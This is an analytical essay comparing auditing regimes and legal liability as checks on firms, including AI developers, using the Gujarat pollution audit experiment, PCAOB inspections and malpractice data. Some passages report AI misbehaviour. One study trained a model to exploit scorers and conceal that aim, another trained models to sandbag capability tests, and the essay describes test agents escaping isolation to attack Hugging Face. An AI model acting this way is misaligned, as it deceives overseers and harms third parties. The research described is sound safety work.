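| Share of violations the auditor hid | 65% | 14% |

The last row shows the auditors' miss rate, which fell by more than three-quarters. This rate follows from the other rows if auditors rarely reported violations that didn't exist.

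The reform changed how individual firms reported and did not just attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations under the new rules. Removing a few bad firms from the list would therefore probably have achieved much less than changing the rules.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories in the comparison group. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty comparison factories contributed a lot to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance.

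Better audits reduced pollution only at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is because the regulator was likely to take strong action only against extreme violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10% of its responses when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

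Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, although their estimate of what factories spent on reducing pollution is incomplete.

Suppose the insurer's auditor hid errors at the old Gujarat rate. In a sample of 1,000 files with 20 wrong decisions, it would report only seven. Rechecking 200 of those files would turn up about four wrong decisions, too few to prove much against the auditor. But if the auditor had ten such clients, the rechecks would turn up about 40 wrong decisions, of which it had reported only 14. Rechecks are therefore most useful when a regulator can combine an auditor's results from many clients.

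### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't answer this, because all 233 factories received the whole package. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few for useful estimates.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the factory, and still invent the readings. Rechecks would do less if factories could still choose auditors known for leniency. And if auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

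The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at factories under the new rules then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but it started at the same time for everyone who could receive it, so another change between the two years could be responsible.

So anyone who copies only one part of the reform, such as the central pool, can't count on the same result. Gujarat's regulator changed its permanent rules in January 2015 to include random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. 3ie's summary of the new rules includes neither a central pool nor pay for accuracy, so the new rules may be weaker than those in the experiment. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that did the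 rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Inspections of financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their own auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a body called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected some of these audits. It publishes the share with serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for the six largest firms:

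| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four ("Big Four") together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A serious deficiency means that the auditor did too little work. The company's accounts may still be correct, so these figures are not miss rates like the ones from Gujarat. Inspectors usually can't tell whether the accounts are correct, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its management or books. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), three of 64 audits had serious deficiencies. In one, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a client's revenue and had not tested controls over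 the prices used to record it. None of the three led the client to correct its accounts or Deloitte to change its opinion.

If an auditor approved the insurer's system after reading 20 files, the audit would have a serious deficiency in the same sense. The system might be accurate, but the auditor would have had little basis for concluding that it was.

The rates also don't describe audits in general. Inspectors select most audits for their apparent risk, and the mix changes from year to year, so the PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable over time or between firms. At Deloitte, inspectors picked 12 of the 64 audits at random, and none of those had a serious deficiency. Random selection avoids the bias toward risky audits, but 12 is a small sample. Even if a fifth of all Deloitte's audits had been seriously deficient, inspectors would have had a 7% chance of finding none.

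### Better audits or a weaker inspector?

The drop from 20% to 8% in one year is unlikely to be due to chance in which audits the inspectors selected. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of that at one in 14,000. It estimates that the rate would have been 14% or 17% if earlier trends had continued, and raises the question of whether the audits improved that much or the inspector became more lenient.

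The firms prefer the first explanation. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deficiencies had also been falling before 2025. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, but more lenient inspections could have lowered the rates at all six firms.

The evidence for the second explanation is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB and had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In 2025, the PCAOB published a study of the firms' improvement along with the inspection reports, but in 2026 it published nothing similar about a much larger improvement. All four reports in 2025 had the same date, while those in 2026 were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and the post suggests that some may have succeeded.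 But it acknowledges that this idea requires "piling one speculation on top of another", since the process is secret.

The published deficiency rate alone can't show whether audits have improved or inspectors are reporting fewer of the deficiencies, just as an approval rate can't show how careful reviewers are. If 25% of audits are deficient and inspectors report 80% of those, with no false alarms, the published rate is 20%. It falls to 8% if only 10% of audits are deficient and inspectors still report 80% of them, or if 25% are still deficient but inspectors report only 32% of them.

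Results from other countries give the sceptics some support. *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* (Ho, 2026) reports that regulators in 52 jurisdictions found problems in 292 of the 836 audits they inspected, or 35%. The survey covers the same six international networks of firms, and its rate had risen every year since a low of 26% in 2022. But the survey is too indirect to show that the PCAOB weakened, because the member firms differ between countries and these regulators also concentrate on risky audits.

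A second team could answer the question by inspecting some of the same audits again without seeing the first team's findings. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would also help. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post points out that the PCAOB's rules allow the firms to tell their clients' audit committees which findings disappeared.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial software that helps make decisions about people. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.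 The law sets no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

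Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The auditors may have been honest, but New York's published results could still look too good if employers withhold the bad ones. An employer with a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered it, and publish nothing. It has good reason to, because a rejected applicant could use a published result in a lawsuit. In Gujarat, by contrast, dishonest readings made the reports look too good.

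The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Even if half of these proved unfounded, the department would have missed most of the violations. A second inspection of this kind would help to settle the dispute over the PCAOB.

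### Can auditors find a fault in a model?

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment. An AI model usually has no such measurement, because nobody knows for certain whether it has a hidden fault. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Researchers can get around the missing measurement by planting a fault and asking others to find it, much as the insurer could plant faulty files.

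Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model at Anthropic to exploit flaws in the automated scorers that developers use in training. The model learned, for example, that these scorers gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine its internal workings and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not find it.

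The experiment was very small, with only four teams and one model, but the result suggests that an auditor's access may matter as much as its skill. A company that chooses its own auditor can also decide what the auditor sees.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. When they combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Those agents used 2025 models, and current models would probably do better.

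Teams in such a game expect to find a fault, and the first experiment couldn't measure false alarms because every team examined a faulty model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, included honest models too. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests of dangerous abilities, and another group tried to identify them but couldn't reliably tell them from the honest ones. Brief extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of deception would raise false alarms.

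These experiments measure whether capable auditors can find a fault when they want to, while the Gujarat experiment measured whether auditors would report violations that any competent team could find. An AI auditor could fail in either way, so a reader can't tell from a clean report alone whether the model is sound, the auditor missed a fault, or the auditor found one and didn't report it.

### The White House accord

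On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

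The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The original text had no dates, but in December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies may hire them a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves.

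The accord differs from the Gujarat reform in almost every respect that could affect an auditor's honesty:

| | Gujarat reform | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company, unless it arranges something else |
| Fee | Fixed in advance, enough to cover the work | Open to negotiation |
| Who may audit | Firms the regulator has certified | Not defined |
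| What the auditor tests | Listed pollutants, against legal limits | Whether the company's own controls work |
| Rechecks | 20% of readings, unannounced | None announced |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | None announced |
| Who gets the report | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for a bad result | Up to closure | None in law |

The last two rows may matter most. Factories in Gujarat polluted less when a regulator with the power to close them was likely to see an honest report and act on it. Under the accord, the report goes to the company's own board, and the commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe do not include publishing it. A company that faces lawsuits over its models, as OpenAI does, has a further reason to keep a critical report private.

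The accord is still better than no outside auditor, which is the realistic alternative for some of these controls. Directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But the old system in Gujarat also had outside auditors, and they hid about two-thirds of the violations.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Eleven days before the accord, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. They will be able to watch models during training, talk to staff and report incidents. If the experiment with four teams is a guide, this access should help them find faults that an outsider would miss.

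Their independence is more doubtful. Anthropic will pay for the work, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture may therefore have more to lose from a dispute than the evaluation fee. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

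Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Twelve research organisations that evaluate AI have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members share donors and staff with each other and with the AI industry. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's own standard for independence. He argues that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a critical report.

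Bak-Coleman's argument shows that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but it isn't evidence that any of them filed a misleading report. Gujarat had such evidence because somebody repeated the measurements. In a comparable check on AI evaluators, a second team would repeat some tests on the same version of a model, or the organiser would plant a fault that nobody else knew about. Even with pooled funding, evaluators would still fear losing access as long as companies could choose them.

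### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from firms that sell audits. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, says in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent review of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

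Both have a commercial interest. Schellman provides the accredited assessments that Desai discusses, and strict qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. The point about undercutting is still sound, because the market price of an audit in Gujarat had fallen well below the cost of doing one properly.

Qualifications and disclosure are much less convincing remedies. Gujarat already required certification, technical degrees and a change of auditor every few years, and auditors still filed false reports. Independent review of auditors' work, which resembles the rechecks, is the most promising of Desai's proposals, provided the reviewer repeats some of the tests instead of only reading the files. Neither commentary is a good reason to let clients choose their auditors, which is the part of the arrangement that audit firms have the least interest in changing.

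### Public auditors or licensed private ones

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries and recommends dividing AI audits between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that require access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public supervision could audit security and management, and run tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, as in nuclear safety.

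A public auditor doesn't depend on the company it audits for its next contract, but that independence doesn't guarantee good audits. New York's enforcement department apparently missed most of the violations at 32 companies. If the sceptics are right about the PCAOB, political pressure can weaken an inspector within a year or two. Government also has to compete for experts with companies that can pay them far more.

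Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose something in between. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

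Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a company would have the same reason to pick a lenient regulator as a factory in Gujarat had to pick a lenient auditor. The main safeguard is the threat to withdraw a licence. Gujarat had that too, but it did little good because the state's regulator seldom had independent readings to catch a false report. The proposal therefore depends on the government measuring outcomes for itself. It could measure wrongful refusals of insurance claims by having experts recheck a random sample, but it couldn't use outcomes to judge regulators on catastrophes that have never happened, since a careless regulator and a careful one would both have a record of zero.

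The Gujarat reform would also be easier to copy for insurers than for the developers of the most advanced models. In its first year it had 42 audit firms and 233 factories to assign to them. The accord covers six companies, and few organisations have the skill to test their models, so random assignment would have few possible pairings to draw from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, as auditors of AI developers probably do.

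A regulator could repeat the experiment with 100 insurers. It could let half of them hire their own auditors, randomly assign auditors to the other half, and pay the assigned auditors from a levy on the whole industry. At $20 a file, auditing 1,000 claims would cost $20,000, and independently rechecking 200 of them would add $4,000. The regulator would also have to recheck files at the insurers that chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors, to find out how many errors they had hidden.

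## Liability: evidence from courts, claims and insurance

Unlike an auditor, who examines a company whether or not anyone has complained, a court acts only if somebody sues, and then hears only that case. American medical malpractice provides the best evidence on how much harm this leaves out, because researchers can read hospital records and judge which patients received careless treatment. They can then estimate the chance that a victim sues and the chance that the legal system gets the case wrong, which are both inputs to Shavell's model and its extensions. Because nearly all doctors carry insurance, malpractice provides less evidence than the first AI cases on whether defendants can pay.

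### How many injured patients sue

The Harvard Medical Practice Study looked for injuries caused by negligent care in New York hospitals in 1984. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients with statewide malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had made a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that 1.53% of negligently injured patients made a claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

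The same paper estimates that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. That ratio overstates the share of victims who claimed, because most of the claims in the sample were about care that the reviewers did not consider negligent. If only 1.53% of the victims claimed, they filed about 420 of the 3,570 claims. The reviewers worked from medical records, though, and a lawsuit may uncover negligence that the records don't show.

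People whose insurance claims are wrongly refused at least get a letter, while these patients may never find out that their surgeon made a mistake. But if claimants sued at the same rate as the patients, the insurer's 1,000 wrongful refusals would lead to 15 lawsuits a year.

### What happens to the claims

In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five liability insurers and judge whether a medical error had injured the patient. The doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file.

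| Doctors' judgement | Claims | Share paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 889 | 73% | $521,560 |
| Injury, but no error | 515 | 28% | $313,205 |
| No injury | 37 | 16% | – |

If a payment by the defendant counts as flagging an error, the legal system missed 27% of the errors in these claims and raised false alarms on 28% of the injuries without error. That gives it a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the radiologists who read mammograms at work. These figures describe the whole system, not just juries, since only 15% of the claims ended in a verdict. Patients who went to trial won 43% of the time if there had been an error and 9% if there had not, so trials produced fewer false alarms than settlements but more misses.

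The share of claims paid rose steadily with the strength of the evidence of error, from 19% where the doctors saw little or none to 84% where they were virtually certain. But the doctors knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgments and made the system look more accurate than it was. When a second doctor reread a tenth of the files, the two doctors agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error.

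Multiplying the two results (1.53% of victims claim, and 73% of valid claims succeed) suggests that about one negligently injured patient in 90 receives any money. This figure is rough because the studies cover different years and define negligence slightly differently. Still, most victims who go unpaid clearly do so because they never claim. If courts and insurers never made a mistake, one victim in 65 would be paid, a smaller improvement than would come from doubling the number of victims who claim.

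The process is also slow and expensive. Claims closed five years after the injury on average, and a third took six years or more. Lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. This is much lower than the estimates of a dollar or more that Shavell cites, partly because it counts the whole payment as compensation, including the roughly 35% that went to patients' lawyers. Measured against what the patients kept, the cost was about 84 cents per dollar.

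### What the figures mean for the models

In Shavell's example, an accident at the most dangerous company would do $100,000 of harm. If that company could pay in full but expected to pay for only one accident in 90, it would spend $47 on care instead of the ideal $92, and its accidents would be about 90 times as common. Shavell's own worst case assumed that half of all victims sue.

The error rates matter for Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that court mistakes can drive safe products off the market. In the earlier example, courts recognised 80% of unsafe AI systems and wrongly condemned 20% of safe ones. If those rates were 73% and 28%, damages would have to rise from $12.5 million to about $13.7 million to make precautions worthwhile, and the maker of a safe system would expect to pay about $192,000 instead of $125,000. The example assumes that every accident leads to a suit. If few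 do, both safe and unsafe companies have much less to fear from courts.

The factor of 90 is only illustrative, because it depends on an invented accident curve and leaves out doctors' reasons to be careful apart from lawsuits. To find out how much liability adds to those reasons, researchers need places where the law changed or where some patients can't sue.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make care safer?

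The American military's health system comes close to an experiment on liability. During the period studied, active-duty patients could sue over negligent care in civilian hospitals but not in military ones, while retirees and family members could sue in both. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the care that active-duty patients received in the two kinds of hospital. Because some of the difference could come from the hospitals themselves, they subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in both. They also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care.

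Immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of Frakes and Gruber's paper, reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower and that there was no evidence of worse outcomes. It also notes that military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and that their active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Bad outcomes were therefore rare. The paper's appendix reports 0.47 deaths within 90 days per 100 patients, so a 10% increase in deaths would have meant about one more death for every 2,100 patients. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

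Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that weaker liability made hospitals less safe. They studied caps on non-economic damages, which limit compensation for harms like pain and suffering. Nora Freeman Engstrom described a working-paper version in a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online legal journal. Five states adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, and Zabinski and Black compared changes in their avoidable injury rates with those in 26 states that didn't. If injuries had risen from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients in the first group and from 10 to 11 in the second, they would have attributed the extra injury per 1,000 to the caps. The increase they attributed to the caps was actually 10% to 15%. It appeared gradually, and deaths did not noticeably rise.

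Zabinski and Black acknowledge that the comparison fails if something else changed in those five states at about the same time. They also measured injuries using hospital bills, which leave many out. But the results were similar across the five states and across different kinds of injury.

Most other research has found little or nothing. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, some of which appear in more than one row here:

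| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | At least limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents | 12 | 7 | 5 |

### Why the findings differ

One reason is that studies measure different outcomes. Outside childbirth, studies found associations in five of the 12 sets of results on measures such as safety incidents, but in only five of 27 on deaths and admissions. This fits Zabinski and Black's finding that hospitals made more mistakes after the caps, but mostly nonfatal ones. A study would miss such an effect if it counted only deaths or stopped a year after the law changed.

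Another problem is that the quality of care can affect liability. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial on the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability by measures such as the number of claims or the cost of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims. If claims also make doctors more careful, the two effects may cancel out, and the study will find no association. Studies that use changes in the law are less vulnerable to this problem, but many doctors don't know what their state's law is or when it changes.

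The threat of liability is also weak to begin with. Few victims sue, insurance pays when they do, and Engstrom notes that a doctor's claims record usually doesn't affect the premium. Sage and Underhill add that a doctor has little reason to change unless good care prevents lawsuits. That connection is loose, because injuries without error lead to payment 28% of the time. We shouldn't expect removing a weak threat to do much, so these studies are poor evidence about what strong liability would achieve.

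The most recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), covers more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that damage caps reduce spending without generally harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in weaker liability, funded the work. The review acknowledges its main difficulty, that a finding of no effect may only mean the estimate was too imprecise. Among the better-designed studies of caps and care outside childbirth, it lists two that found fewer accidental deaths, several that found no change, and two that found harm. Based on this evidence, current malpractice law probably prevents some less serious injuries, but any effect on deaths is too small or too inconsistent for researchers to agree that it exists.

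Evidence from road accidents is no clearer. Engstrom describes research on places that replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance. Some researchers found that deaths rose in New Zealand and Quebec after the change, while others found no effect in American states.

### Liability does change behaviour

The 22% difference in testing is large, and doctors are clearly responding to the law when they order fewer tests because nobody can sue them. But the extra tests did patients no measurable good, and may have been useful mainly as evidence in the doctor's defense at trial.

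AI companies could react in the same way, with longer disclaimers and thicker files of test results. The health insurer might approve more doubtful claims, since only refusals lead to lawsuits. In the terms of signal detection theory, lawsuits would then change the insurer's criterion without improving its sensitivity, because the system would be no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. Patients would face fewer wrongful refusals, but policyholders would pay for more treatments that the policy excludes.

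The standard of care that courts require may matter more than the amount they award. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it got worse after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. A court might therefore do more good by explaining which tests a careful AI developer would have run than by awarding larger damages without explanation, though few courts have done this so far.

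### Character.AI and the ability to pay

Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports.

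Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company mainly blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. According to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), those costs were "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". So the bankruptcy is some evidence that little may be left for victims when a company fails mainly for reasons other than liability, but not that liability destroys AI companies.

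A buyer won the auction for the platform in early December. Character.AI announced a bid of over $32 million, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports $24.7 million in cash for the platform, its models and 21 million user accounts. The court still has to approve the sale. Suppose the company has $32 million to distribute and owes $50 million. If the families won another $50 million and ranked equally with the other creditors, each creditor would receive 32 cents on the dollar. The families would probably get less, because bankruptcy costs and any secured loans are paid first. Liability insurance or a solvent co-defendant could improve their position. Where the law makes defendants jointly and severally liable, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of them.

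In Shavell's model, a company knows its assets when it decides how much to spend on care. An AI start-up's assets can disappear within months. Investors once valued Character.AI at over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company looked wealthy while it was designing its product, but most of its value depended on future profits and couldn't be used to pay a judgment if those profits never came. When a claim takes five years to resolve, the victim's compensation can depend on what the defendant is still worth by then.

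Bankruptcy also puts some victims' interests in conflict with others'. The families, as creditors, gain from a high sale price, and users' private conversations are part of what makes the business valuable. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes an objection from the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data. Character.AI says that the data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. A judge whose task is to get the most for creditors is poorly placed to decide how much privacy everyone else should keep.

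### OpenAI and the time a lawsuit takes

The defendant in California's case against OpenAI has far more money. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

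California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on this yet. If the case took as long as the average malpractice claim, it would end in 2031. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved many times.

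METR needed only weeks to explain what happened, so a lawsuit is not the fastest way to find out. But a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold, and Sage and Underhill count the discovery of such facts among the purposes of liability. A court can also make the company pay, whereas the White House accord, which OpenAI signed two months after the break-in, has no legal force.

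The incident is also close to the kind of accident for which Weil would add punitive damages, because the agents escaped their operator's control and did limited damage. But METR's findings on the agents' motives would only slightly help a court estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### A chatbot and a C$650 mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the clearest decisions on harm from an AI system, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

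The case went unusually well for the customer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the correct policy was on the airline's website, and the tribunal handles small claims at low cost, usually without lawyers. The case still took 15 months. If only 1.5% of customers with the same problem brought a claim and won as Moffatt did, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$12 on average, far less than the C$650 it cost the customer. A patient whose insurer wrongly refused a knee operation would have much more at stake but would find the error harder to prove, because the evidence is in the insurer's system and in a medical file that experts may read differently.

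### Easier proof in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this difficulty. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if it refuses, or if a defect seems likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer then has to disprove the defect.

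In Shavell's terms, the directive should make suits more likely and reduce the share of valid claims that fail. Presumptions may also lead courts to call more sound products defective, though nobody can yet say how many more. The directive doesn't give manufacturers more money or require them to carry insurance.

It would do little for most of the health insurer's customers, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as an unpaid hospital bill. A patient whose condition got worse during a wrongful delay could perhaps claim against the company that made the software, but would still have to link the injury to a defect. Claims that the insurer used the system carelessly depend on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because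 it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Insurers as overseers

A liability insurer can inspect a company before any harm occurs and charge it more if its testing is poor. This could make up for two weaknesses of courts, since the insurer acts early and has money when the company doesn't. However, it only works if insurers are willing to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A general liability policy with such an exclusion won't pay if the company's chatbot injures or defames someone, so victims again depend on the company's own assets. But some insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with its own safety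 standard and tests of the customer's AI agents.

An inspector that also insures the company has an advantage over an ordinary auditor because it pays for the faults it overlooks, whereas the auditors in Gujarat lost nothing when they hid a violation. Competition for customers could still make it lenient, especially if large claims are years away.

There is little evidence so far that AI insurance has reduced harm, and the record of medical malpractice insurance is discouraging. Most American states require doctors to insure, yet insurers seldom charge careless doctors more. One likely reason is that each doctor faces too few claims for insurers to judge how careful that doctor is. Sage and Underhill expect better results when hospitals bear the liability, because a hospital can manage risk across all its staff. An AI model with millions of users would also produce enough claims for insurers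 to judge it, but developers replace models so often that those claims may concern a model no longer in use. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers in general do much less to prevent losses than many scholars believe.

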